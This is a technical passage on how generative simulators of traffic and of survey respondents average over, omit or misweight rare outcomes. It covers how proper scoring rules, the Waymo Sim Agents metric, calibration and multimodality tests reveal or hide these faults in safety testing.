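In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove a general limit for models that imitate recorded actions. The more smoothly a model's output varies with its input noise, the fewer widely separated outcomes it can produce with substantial probability. In two of their navigation tasks, the output changed sharply between routes, and 100% and 99% of the generated paths succeeded. In two others, it changed more smoothly, and only 47% and 41% succeeded,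 although the model produced nearly every route. The second pair of tasks had 16 routes each, while the first pair had two and four, so smoothness may not explain the whole difference.

Diffusion models can also generate values between real outcomes. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It sometimes produced numbers between neighbouring clusters, where the training data had none. This happened less often with more training data or when the clusters were further apart. The effect of distance need not contradict the limit that Datres and colleagues prove. A wider gap requires a sharper change, but their limit applies to a network of given sharpness, and training can make a network sharper.

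Aithal and colleagues found that the model's prediction of the finished result fluctuated more during the last steps of generation when that result was invented than when it was valid. In artificial datasets, a filter based on these fluctuations removed over 95% of invented outcomes and kept 96% of valid ones.

Some tasks don't need a method that separates outcomes. Datres and colleagues estimated that several common robot benchmarks have only 1.0 to 1.2 distinct courses of action per situation, and a model that predicts the average does well on them. On a real robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, such a model failed every time, while another model that produced only one of the two grasps succeeded 85% of the time. A robot only has to choose one action that works, but a simulator of other people has to reproduce all the actions they might choose.

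### Latent variables and hidden causes

Many generators contain a latent variable, z, which can stand for a hidden cause:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | x) dz

If z can only be "heading left" or "heading right", this is the mixture of two groups at the junction. During training, one part of the model infers z from the recorded outcome, and another part learns to reproduce the outcome from x and z. When the simulator is used, it doesn't have the outcome, so it draws z at random from p(z | x).

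The model can also stop using z during training. Datres and colleagues prove that to reproduce K equally common outcomes exactly, z must carry at least ln K nats of information about the outcome beyond what x provides, which is one bit for two outcomes. A common training penalty keeps the values of z inferred in training similar to those drawn in use, but it also limits this information to at most a constant divided by the penalty's weight, β. When β is too high, z no longer identifies the outcome, and the model may predict the average again. Datres and colleagues warn that the default β of 10 in ACT, a robot control method, is likely to have this effect.

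In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) give each simulated road user a latent variable that describes its driving style. They score every recorded path on safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, and put the four scores on a common scale. The latent variable consists of these scores plus random noise. A flow model learns to generate paths from the map, the recent past and the latent variable. Engineers can change a score to request, for example, more cautious traffic.

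The latent variable summarizes how someone drove, but not why. A driver who is lost and a driver who is reading a message may both slow down and receive the same scores, but they would react differently if the car in front braked. Lu and colleagues do not claim to recover drivers' real preferences. The four scores may also be the same for a left turn and a right turn, in which case the flow model's noise determines which turn it predicts.

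The effect of changing a score depends on how Lu and colleagues defined it. The speed score rises as vehicles slow down. In an early version of the simulator, requesting a higher speed score made many vehicles stop, and average speed fell to 61% of the recorded level, compared with 95% in the final version. Requesting better road-keeping raised the road-keeping score by 0.61 when they measured it relative to what is normal for the scene, but on a direct measure of leaving the road, the score got slightly worse, falling by 0.12. An engineer who relied on the label alone could wrongly believe that a test covered careful drivers.

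A latent variable can represent the wrong cause even if it reproduces every single-car statistic. Suppose that all drivers at the junction go left on the 60% of days when a diversion sign is up, and none do on other days. A simulator that draws a separate destination for each car also sends 60% of cars left. But the probability that ten cars in a row go left on the same day is 60% in reality and 0.6% in the simulator.

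Ma and colleagues represent the habits of short-video viewers with a latent variable whose distribution depends on each viewer's history. For speed, their model often outputs only the mean watch time for a given value of the latent variable. This output is a point prediction, even though the model contains a distribution.

### Prediction sets in separate pieces

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of outcomes with a guaranteed success rate. In the version known as split conformal prediction, developers keep some recorded cases out of training and use them for calibration. To build sets that contain the real outcome at least 90% of the time, they take these steps:

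- They score how badly the model predicted each calibration case, for example with −ln p(y | x).
- They sort the n scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 cases, this is the 900th smallest score.
- For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose score is no higher than that.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, provided that the new case comes from the same process as the calibration cases. The score determines the shape of the set. If the score is the distance from the conditional mean, the set at the junction runs from about −28.7 to 20.7 metres and includes the whole wall. If the score is −ln p(y | x), computed from the correct mixture, the set consists of two separate intervals, from −21.8 to −18.2 metres and from 18.5 to 21.5 metres. Both sets contain 90% of outcomes, but the total width of the second is less than a seventh that of the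 first. Chen and colleagues build sets of a similar shape from bands around each peak, and prove that these can be smaller than bands around the mean.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the forecast is always wrong for a small group. Suppose that 5% of the vehicles at the junction are delivery vans that stop before the split. If the forecast sets contain the real outcome for 95% of the other vehicles but for none of the vans, they are right for 0.95 × 95% = 90.25% of all vehicles, which still meets the guarantee.

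Developers can calibrate prediction sets for vans separately if the model can recognize vans. This takes at least 9 recorded vans for a 90% set and at least 99 for a 99% set. When a hidden cause defines the group, the model has no basis for selecting the right set. The developer of the emotional-support chatbot has no data on which users have other people to talk to. The developer could ask a sample of users whether they do, then check how often the sets contain the real outcome for those who have nobody.

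### How each failure changes a test result

Suppose a driverless car under test collides with 1% of the cars that go left at the junction and 5% of those that go right. The table shows the collision rate that different simulators would produce, assuming cars that hit the wall never reach the car under test.

| | Left | Right | Into the wall | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6% |
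| Averaging error | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Omitted outcome | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Wrong weights | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Invented outcomes | 48% | 32% | 20% | 2.1% |

Every faulty simulator in the table makes the car look safer than it is. If left turns were the dangerous ones, omitting right turns would make the car look more dangerous than it is.

Wrong weights are the easiest fault to correct. The rollouts still contain both branches, so engineers can measure a collision rate for each and combine the rates in the proportions they observe on real roads. They can also discard invented outcomes that break a known rule, such as driving through a wall. In the table, discarding them would restore the correct rate, because the invented paths replaced left and right turns in proportion. If the rollouts omit an outcome, engineers have nothing to reweight and may not notice that it is missing.

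Predicted futures can also be plausible for each road user but inconsistent together. MultiPath predicts a separate distribution for each road user. For example, two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and each goes first half the time. If a simulator draws from the two distributions independently, both cars enter the gap in 25% of rollouts and both wait in another 25%, though neither happens in reality.

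SMART-R1 reduces this problem but does not rule it out. It draws each road user's next movement separately, based on what everyone has done so far, so both cars can set off together and react only at the next step. Engineers have to examine the joint distribution to find such errors, because each car taken alone still goes first exactly half the time.

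## Scores that reveal a missing outcome

Developers compare simulators by scoring their forecasts against recorded outcomes. Every score overlooks some faults, and squared error overlooks the averaging error that it produces in training. Suppose the developer of the emotional-support chatbot has four forecasts of how users' distress will change:

- The true distribution, in which 90% of users improve by about 3 points and 10% get worse by about 27.
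- A point forecast of zero for every user.
- A normal curve with the same mean and variance as the true distribution.
- The improving group alone, which leaves out the 10% who get worse.

The table shows each forecast's expected score over many users. Lower is better in every column. Squared error is computed from the mean of each forecast.

| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
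| True distribution | 81.25 | 2.9 | 1.05 |
| Point forecast of zero | 81.25 | 5.4 | infinite |
| Normal curve | 81.25 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Improving group alone | 90.25 | 3.2 | 181 |

The first three forecasts all have a mean of zero, so squared error gives them the same score. The scores in the other two columns distinguish them, but differ in how heavily they penalize leaving out the harmed tenth.

### The log score and the CRPS

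A proper score is best, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well, as *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) explains. The log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) both meet this condition. If y is the real outcome, p is the forecast's density, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then:

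log score = −ln p(y)

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The first term of the CRPS measures how far the forecast is from the outcome. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) points out that this term alone would favour a forecast of a single value, so the second term gives credit for spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The forecast of zero scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.4. For the true distribution, the first term averages 5.86 and the credit is half of that, so the score is 2.93. A forecast of the improving group alone scores 3.51 − 0.28 = 3.23.

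A second formula, given in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), explains why the omission costs only 0.3. It defines the CRPS as the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the real outcome, added up over all values. On average, a wrong forecast F therefore loses this much to the true distribution G:

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

If a forecast leaves out a group with share w, the two curves differ by w over the distance d between the groups, so the loss is about d × w². For the chatbot, this is 30 × 0.1² = 0.3. If only 1% of users got worse by the same amount, the loss would be 0.003, and a developer could easily mistake it for noise.

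The log score of the same forecast is 181 because the harmed users are 60 standard deviations from the forecast's centre. The penalty is much smaller if the forecast includes the group at all. A forecast that puts the harmed group at 1% instead of 10% scores 1.20, only 0.14 worse than the true distribution. A developer who looks only for very bad log scores will find omitted outcomes but may miss a tenfold underestimate.

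*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes the CRPS as more robust than the log score because it stays finite even when a forecast gave the real outcome zero probability. This is convenient in a forecasting contest, where one bad week could otherwise ruin an entry's overall score, but it is a drawback in a safety case, because the developer most needs to find outcomes to which the simulator gave zero probability.

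The CRPS can also mislead developers who look at single cases. Suppose the simulator gives the true distribution. A user whose distress doesn't change gets a CRPS of 2.5, and a user who gets worse by 27 points gets 24, although the forecast gave the second outcome a 10% share and the first almost none. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) calls similar results for two-peaked forecasts "unfortunate" and argues for local scores, such as the log score, which depend only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The true distribution still has the best average CRPS, but a list of the worst individual scores is a poor guide to what the simulator left out.

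If developers score only the users who got worse, the best forecast is that everyone gets worse by 27 points, because false alarms aren't counted. Biegert and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, in their comparison of weather models. The physics-based model tended to score better when they counted only the record-breaking events that occurred, but the AI models generally scored better when they counted every case and gave extremes more weight.

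### The closest of several guesses

Researchers often judge traffic forecasters such as MultiPath by the error of the closest guess:

best-of-K distance = smallest of |x₁ − y|, …, |x_K − y|

This measure rewards a simulator for including the real outcome among its guesses. It doesn't account for how many guesses were far away or whether they were possible, so it can give a better score to a forecast with the wrong proportions. Six draws from the true distribution for the chatbot all miss the harmed group 53% of the time, and the average distance to the closest draw is about 1.7 points. A forecast that gives each group a share of one half overstates the harmed group fivefold, but its six draws all miss a user's group only 1.6% of the time, and the average distance is less than half as large.

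### Several outcomes at once

The CRPS deals with one quantity at a time. The energy score extends it to a list of quantities, such as the positions of every car, and replaces the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two lists:

energy score = average of ‖X − y‖ − ½ × average of ‖X − X′‖

Given M rollouts, *STIPP* (2026) estimates the second average from the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different rollouts. This removes a bias that depends on M.

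The variogram score compares the differences between quantities instead of the quantities themselves:

variogram score = sum over pairs i, j of wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The weights w and the power p are the developer's choice, and p is often 0.5.

The example of two cars meeting at a narrow gap shows how these scores differ. Each car's outcome is 1 if it enters and 0 if it waits, and the first row of the table is the true distribution. In the table, the variogram score counts the pair of cars once, and the log score uses the probability of the two cars' combined outcome.

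| Forecast | CRPS per car | Energy score | Variogram score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car enters, each half the time | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Each car decides independently | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The same car always enters | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 | infinite |

The CRPS gives the second forecast the best possible score, although both cars sometimes enter the gap in it. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) found the same problem in a larger simulation, where the CRPS did not distinguish a wrong model from the true one because each variable taken alone had the same distribution in both. The variogram score penalizes the second forecast for treating the cars as independent, but it gives the best possible score to the third, in which one car never gets through. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) accordingly classes the variogram score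 as proper but not strictly proper. Developers who use it also need to score each quantity separately.

The energy score is strictly proper and ranks all three forecasts correctly. In practice, errors in the individual quantities can change the score so much that they hide errors in how those quantities combine.

### Sea levels at eight stations

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, tested whether a generator that does well on each quantity also gets the combinations right. They trained a diffusion model to predict weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida. For each of 184 starting weeks between 2022 and 2025, the model generated 500 possible futures at 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. The comparison forecast consisted of 500 random draws from past sea levels at the same time of year. They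 expressed each result as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's score ÷ score of the historical draws)

Positive skill means that the model scored better than the historical draws. The model had positive skill at all four lead times under the CRPS but scored worse than the draws at all four under the variogram score. The energy score did not reveal the fault, showing positive skill at short lead times and no significant difference at longer ones.

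To find out why, Howard and Barnes shuffled the 500 values at each station separately. This leaves each station's forecast unchanged but destroys the connections between stations. The energy score barely changed, but the variogram score changed a lot. The model had therefore learned real connections between stations, but not accurately enough. The largest deficit was between Atlantic City and the southern tip of Manhattan, whose sea levels almost always rise and fall together. The model may have overestimated how closely they do so.

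The model had only 26 years of data to learn from, which could have explained the result. Howard and Barnes therefore turned to Lorenz-96, a set of 40 simple equations that behave somewhat like the atmosphere and can generate unlimited data. They trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years. In forecasts five days ahead, both kinds of skill improved with more data, but variogram skill stayed below CRPS skill. At ten days, CRPS skill kept growing while variogram skill stayed near zero. More data did not close the gap, but unlike the sea-level model, these models never did clearly worse than historical draws.

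A gap between two skill scores is hard to interpret alone, because a perfect forecast might not have equal skill under both. Comparison with other methods gives better evidence. Howard and Barnes ran the Lorenz equations themselves from slightly altered starting points, with the same spread as the diffusion model's futures. Variogram skill was then 91% of CRPS skill, compared with 75% for the diffusion model and at most 58% for an AI model that gives one prediction per starting point. The equations had also generated the data, an advantage that no forecaster of real seas has. The experiment shows that better joint forecasts were possible, but not that every learned model must fall short of them.

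### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public test for traffic simulators. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and a map, then must generate 32 rollouts of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. Waymo is not running a formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open (Waymo, *Challenges*).

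The score is based on the likelihood of what really happened:

- For each scored road user, the test measures speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions, departures from the road and several other features in all 32 rollouts.
- It sorts the simulated values of each feature into a histogram and looks up the share of values in the same bin as the real one.
- It averages the logarithms of these shares over time and converts the result back into a likelihood between 0 and 1.
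- It combines the features and scenes into a weighted average, called realism. Higher is better.

Lu and colleagues report a score of 0.40 for a simulator that keeps every road user at constant velocity and 0.79 for SMART-R1. The closest of the constant-velocity simulator's 32 rollouts is on average 7.5 metres from the real paths, compared with 1.3 metres for SMART-R1. *BehaviorGPT* (2024) includes the same constant-velocity figure among the 2024 results, and Waymo changed the scoring in 2025, so the comparison may mix two versions, but the difference is too large for that to change the ranking.

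A replay of the real traffic scores 0.83 rather than 1 because the histogram of a single drive spreads over many bins. SMART-R1 is therefore close to the practical maximum. But Pei and colleagues trained it to raise this score, so its result is weaker evidence of realism than the same score from a simulator trained without it.

The scoring also limits the penalty for an omitted outcome. Montali and colleagues add 0.1 to the count in every bin so that an empty bin does not produce an infinite log score. If nobody collides in 32 rollouts but a collision occurs in reality, the collision's likelihood is 0.1 ÷ 32.2, or about 0.003. The final score averages likelihoods rather than their logarithms, so this scene scores close to zero on collisions. If every rollout omits an outcome that occurs in 1% of scenes, the average for that feature falls by at most about 0.01.

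Averaging likelihoods can even give a higher score to a simulator that omits a real outcome. Suppose a scene has one road user, who collides in 1% of real cases. A simulator with the correct collision rate has an expected collision score of 0.977. A simulator in which this road user never collides scores 0.987, because it gains a little in each of the 99 cases out of 100 without a collision and loses at most one point in the other. The collision score is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Several entrants in 2023 built simulators that filtered out collisions, and Montali and colleagues warned that this removes rare events from the distribution. Filtering can also remove collisions that the car under test would have caused, which makes that car look safer than it is.

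Thirty-two rollouts are also too few to reveal rare outcomes. Even with a perfect simulator, an outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from all 32 about 72% of the time. Thirty-two rollouts per scene are enough to rank entries over some 44,000 scenes, but a safety case about rare collisions needs far more.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested what affects the realism score. Exact replays on a cleaned dataset scored 0.82. Adding one collision to every rollout lowered the score to 0.57, but adding collisions at every moment of a single rollout barely changed it. The score counts only whether a road user collides during a rollout and doesn't account for when events happen or how severe they are.

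A simulator can also raise its realism score by reproducing errors in the recorded data. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of the recorded paths and departures from the road in 16.3%, and attributed nearly all the collisions to labelling errors. A replay of the human drivers with these events removed scored only 0.72.

### Realism and collisions

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared realism scores with collision rates. One model, a version of the SMART simulator that SMART-R1 builds on, learned by imitating 52 days of human driving. The others learned by self-play, in which copies of a model drive among one another and are rewarded for reaching their destinations and penalized for colliding or leaving the road. Some of the self-play models were also trained to stay close to a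 small sample of human driving.

| Model | Realism | Collisions among copies of itself | At-fault collisions among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.755 | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play without human driving | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The most realistic model collided with copies of itself about 30 times as often as the model in the second row. Engineers who used it to simulate traffic would see many crashes that wouldn't happen on real roads. Low collision rates are less surprising for the self-play models, because their training penalized collisions. The least realistic model caused the most collisions when driving among replayed humans, so realism doesn't simply trade off against safety. The replayed drivers could not react, so these rates don't predict how any of the models would do on a real road.

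Hidden causes may account for some of the unrealistic crashes. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe a driver who brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording car's sensors. Because the recording contains the braking but not the reason for it, a simulator trained on it may make cars stop for no reason. When Wang and colleagues used explicit driving rules to steer a simulator away from such behaviour, its collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but its realism score also fell, from 0.765 to 0.761. The differences are small, but a developer who selected simulators by realism alone would have rejected the change.

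### Calibration checks

A simulator is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For example, among users given a 10% chance of serious deterioration, about 10% should deteriorate seriously. To check a whole distribution, developers can calculate the share of rollouts that ended below the real outcome for each real case. If the simulator is calibrated, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1.

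The faulty forecasts for the chatbot fail this check in recognizable ways. If the forecast includes only the improving group, 10% of real users lie above every rollout. If the forecast is a normal curve, about 86% of users fall between 0.33 and 0.41, because nearly everyone improves by the same few points. Either pattern would help the developer find the missing group if the test data contain enough of its members. A sample of 29 users has a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 10% of users. For a group that makes up one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 users to have the same chance.

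Biegert and colleagues show how to split an average score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall average. Discrimination is how much the forecasts could improve on that score after the best possible correction, and miscalibration is how much worse they score without the correction. In the weather comparison, the models differed mainly in miscalibration. Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because developers can correct the probabilities if the forecasts already distinguish dangerous situations from ordinary ones.

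Like the success rate of a prediction set, calibration over all cases can hide errors within groups. Suppose 60% of drivers turn left at one junction and 40% at another equally busy one, and a simulator swaps the two figures. It still predicts the correct share of left turns overall. Developers can find this error by checking each junction separately, but that doesn't test whether the simulator correctly predicts combinations, such as two cars entering a narrow gap together.

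### Tests for several peaks

The errors of a point forecast can show that it has averaged over distinct outcomes. If the chatbot's developer subtracts the predicted change of zero from each earlier user's real change, the errors cluster around −3 and 27. A plot is enough to see these clusters, and statisticians have formal tests for less obvious cases.

The dip test compares the cumulative distribution of the data with the closest single-peaked one, and the largest gap between the two is the dip. For two tight, widely separated groups, the dip is about half the share of the smaller group, which gives 0.05 for the chatbot. Silverman's test places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps up, as modal regression does, then widens them until only one peak remains. If this takes unusually wide bumps, the data probably have more than one peak. Both tests have trouble detecting small groups.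 A harmed group of 1% produces a dip of 0.005, which chance variation can easily exceed in a sample of a few hundred.

The test results also depend on which cases developers combine. If everyone on one road turns left and everyone on another turns right, the combined data have two peaks, even though the outcome on each road is certain. Conversely, if each situation has two possible outcomes but their positions vary between situations, the combined data can blur into a single peak. Subtracting each situation's prediction from the data helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

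### One recorded outcome per situation

Developers can run a simulator from the same starting point as often as they like and count the peaks in the distribution of its rollouts. But as Waymo's *Sim Agents* notes, a real recording contains only one future for each history, so nobody can directly compare the simulated and real distributions for that situation. If a car turned left, the recording is consistent with a 60% chance of turning left, a 95% chance or complete certainty.

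Proper scores get around this by averaging over many situations. Averaging is enough to rank simulators, but not to show that the best one is good, because nobody knows the lowest score a simulator could achieve. For example, a forecast of 60% left and 40% right at every junction has an expected log score of 0.67 when those shares are correct. This is the best possible score if nothing in the available data helps predict which way each car will turn. But the forecast would get the same score if indicator lights revealed each turn, and a simulator that used the lights could then score close to zero.

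A replay of the recorded future can't serve as the missing benchmark, because it contains information that no simulator could have had. In Lorenz-96, researchers can repeat a starting point exactly and count the real outcomes, but at a junction they have to treat different cars as repetitions of the same situation. The comparison then depends on how well they judge which situations are alike.

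## Simulated people and replayed conversations

Simulated people are easier to check than simulated traffic because researchers can ask the simulation and the person it imitates the same question. They can also ask the person again later, which shows how much of the mismatch between the two answers comes from the person's own inconsistency.

Most simulated people now come from general-purpose language models. Developers build these models to continue text and follow instructions, so they may not reproduce the range of answers a population would give.

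### From a prompt to a digital twin

The simplest way to make a language model simulate a person is to tell it to answer as a survey respondent, without saying which one. A persona adds a description of the respondent, usually demographic facts such as age, education, income and political party. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) describes an influential early version called silicon sampling, in which researchers turned the details of each participant in a US election survey into a first-person backstory and had GPT-3 answer based on it.

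A digital twin is a persona built from much more information about one real person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset covering more than 2,000 Americans, who each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping. One person's questions and answers come to about 128,000 characters. To simulate that person, researchers paste all of this into the prompt of an unmodified model, add a new survey with the answers left blank, and have the model fill them in.

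For each blank, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.7, a common default, an answer with a probability of 10% against a single alternative comes up only about 4% of the time. At zero, the model always gives the most likely answer. Even a model with the right probabilities would therefore underrepresent minority answers at these settings.

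### Two ways to lose a minority

Suppose 60% of people strongly agree with a statement and 40% strongly disagree. The table shows how two faulty simulators would answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Strongly disagree (1) | Neutral (3) | Strongly agree (5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 0% | 60% | 3.4 |
| Simulator that averages across people | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Simulator that gives the commonest answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.0 |

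The first simulator makes an averaging error, since it rounds 3.4 to an answer that nobody gave. The second gives a real answer but omits the minority. A developer who compares averages will probably notice the second fault, because it changes the average much more.

That check can fail when the population has several groups. Suppose a population is split equally between cities and the countryside, and 60% of city dwellers but only 40% of rural residents support a policy. A simulator that gives each persona the most common answer for its group makes every city dweller support the policy and every rural resident oppose it. Overall support is still correct at 50%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 100, and disagreement within each group has disappeared. The simulator lacks what Li and colleagues call structural consistency, which means having the right proportions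 for the whole population, for each group and for every combination of groups, such as young rural women.

Researchers tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, all older models, on questions about abortion and immigration from a 2020 US election survey. The models severely underrepresented minority opinions, and their accuracy at one level of grouping did not carry over to others.

Li and colleagues also offer a proof of why a model might prefer the commonest answer. Let pᵢ be the share of people who hold belief i, with p₁ the largest, and let qᵢ be the probability that the model gives that belief. The chance that the model's answer matches a randomly chosen person's is:

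p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ p₁(q₁ + q₂ + …) = p₁

The model matches the most people by always giving the most common answer. If people split 60/40 between two answers, this matches 60% of them, whereas giving each answer in its true proportion matches 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on average.

The proof depends on what training rewards. Language models first learn to predict text under the log score, which is best when qᵢ equals pᵢ. A push toward the single best answer would have to come from later training or from sampling at a low temperature. Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and contrast it with a simpler one, that some opinions are rare in the training text.

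Some simulators reproduce several common answers but give the rest too rarely. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a number-guessing game in which GPT-4 reproduced the peaks in people's guesses, at 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. The paper calls this tendency towards typical behaviour the "average persona", a term that covers both faults in the table.

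### Why more samples do not restore a missing group

Drawing more answers from a simulator gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's probabilities, even when those differ from the population's. If a simulator of the emotional-support chatbot's users gives serious deterioration a probability of 0.1% instead of the true 10%, a thousand rollouts will contain about one such user and a million will contain about a thousand. The share stays at about 0.1% while its standard error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.003 percentage points, so the developer becomes more certain of a figure that is a hundred times too low.

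Varying the personas helps only if they contain the information that separates the groups. By the law of total variance, a wider range of personas adds variance between personas, but it can't add the missing variance among people who share one. If the model gives every city persona the most common city answer, adding more city personas will never produce a city dweller who opposes the policy.

A developer who suspects that isolation matters can write it into some personas, so that the rollouts include isolated users. But the developer needs other data to find out how common such users are, and the model has to predict accurately how they react to a chatbot.

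### The digital-twin mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the largest direct test of digital twins in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They ran 19 preregistered studies with members of the *Twin-2K-500* panel, covering topics from hiring algorithms to junk fees, then gave the same surveys to each participant's twin. They compared people and twins on 164 outcomes. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that 1,784 people took part.

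Accuracy was one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The table compares prompts that gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 |

The difference between the full twins and those built from demographics alone was not statistically significant. People who answered earlier questions twice matched their own answers with an accuracy of 0.817, compared with 0.748 for the twins. If people's answers spread evenly over a scale, a trivial simulator that always chooses the midpoint has an accuracy of 0.75, about the same as the twins.

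The extra information did help the twins tell people apart. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome. It averaged 0.197, which was higher than with demographics alone. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

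The twins' answers varied too little, with a lower standard deviation than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%). Fuller personas increased the spread, but not to the human level. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of twins with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

Averaging narrows the spread of simulated twins' answers, as it does with weather forecasts. If twins predicted each person's conditional mean perfectly and their answers had a correlation of 0.2 with the real ones, their standard deviation would be a fifth of the human one. A faithful simulator would instead draw each answer at random from the distribution of answers among people who share the same persona. Its answers would have the correct spread, but their correlation with the real ones would fall to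 0.2² = 0.04, because a random draw rarely matches what a particular person said.

Developers therefore can't maximize both how well a simulator matches individuals and how realistic its simulated population is. In the mega-study, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232. A team that selected simulators by this correlation would prefer a temperature of zero, which discards uncommon answers.

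The persona data limited how accurate the predictions could be. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to predict each outcome from the same 500 answers. Even with real responses from 650 people as training data, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variance, so most differences between people depended on chance or on causes that the 500 questions had not captured. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, without using any responses to the new questions. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly improve the results.

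The twins' average answers were often wrong too, differing from the human averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the population average roughly as well as the twins did.

Several of the errors matter for safety tests:

- Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a test that uses them is least reliable for everyone else.
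- When asked about fees and surcharges, twins knew far more than people did. A simulated customer with this knowledge is harder to mislead than a real one.
- Twins exaggerated liberals' support for regulating prices, much as the simulator in the city and countryside example exaggerates the gap between groups.

Twins also reproduced published findings that did not hold for the people they imitated. In a well-known organ-donation experiment, people are more likely to be donors if that is the default. The twins showed a strong default effect, but the mega-study's participants showed none. In a less familiar test with green energy plans, the participants followed the default and the twins didn't. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of the organ-donation experiment. A simulator can therefore pass a test based on classic experiments and still fail on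 a new product.

*Twin-2K-500* contains an extreme case of lost variety. In one decision task, the twins always chose the option that decision theory recommends, while only about 30% of people chose it. A test population made of these twins would leave out the choices of about 70% of the real participants.

### How people change their minds

A safety test of a persuasive or supportive chatbot has to simulate how people change, as well as what they think at the start. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants gave their view on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and gave their view again. Six language models then simulated each participant's second answer from the person's demographics,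 personality scores, familiarity with the topic, first answer and the comments they had read.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average final view. GPT-5-Mini's average was off by only 0.01 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model for individuals, was off by 0.64 points.

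The distributions showed differences that the averages had hidden. The models generally gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. They also changed their views more often than people did, but tended to change them by less. Most real participants did not change their views at all. In a safety test, this pattern would replace a few large changes with many small ones, so the simulated results might never cross a threshold for serious harm.

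The models ranked the comments by how convincing they were, but the models' rankings had almost no correlation with those of the people they simulated. Each model's rankings were also more alike across personas than people's rankings were, so an argument that persuades only a minority would be easy to miss.

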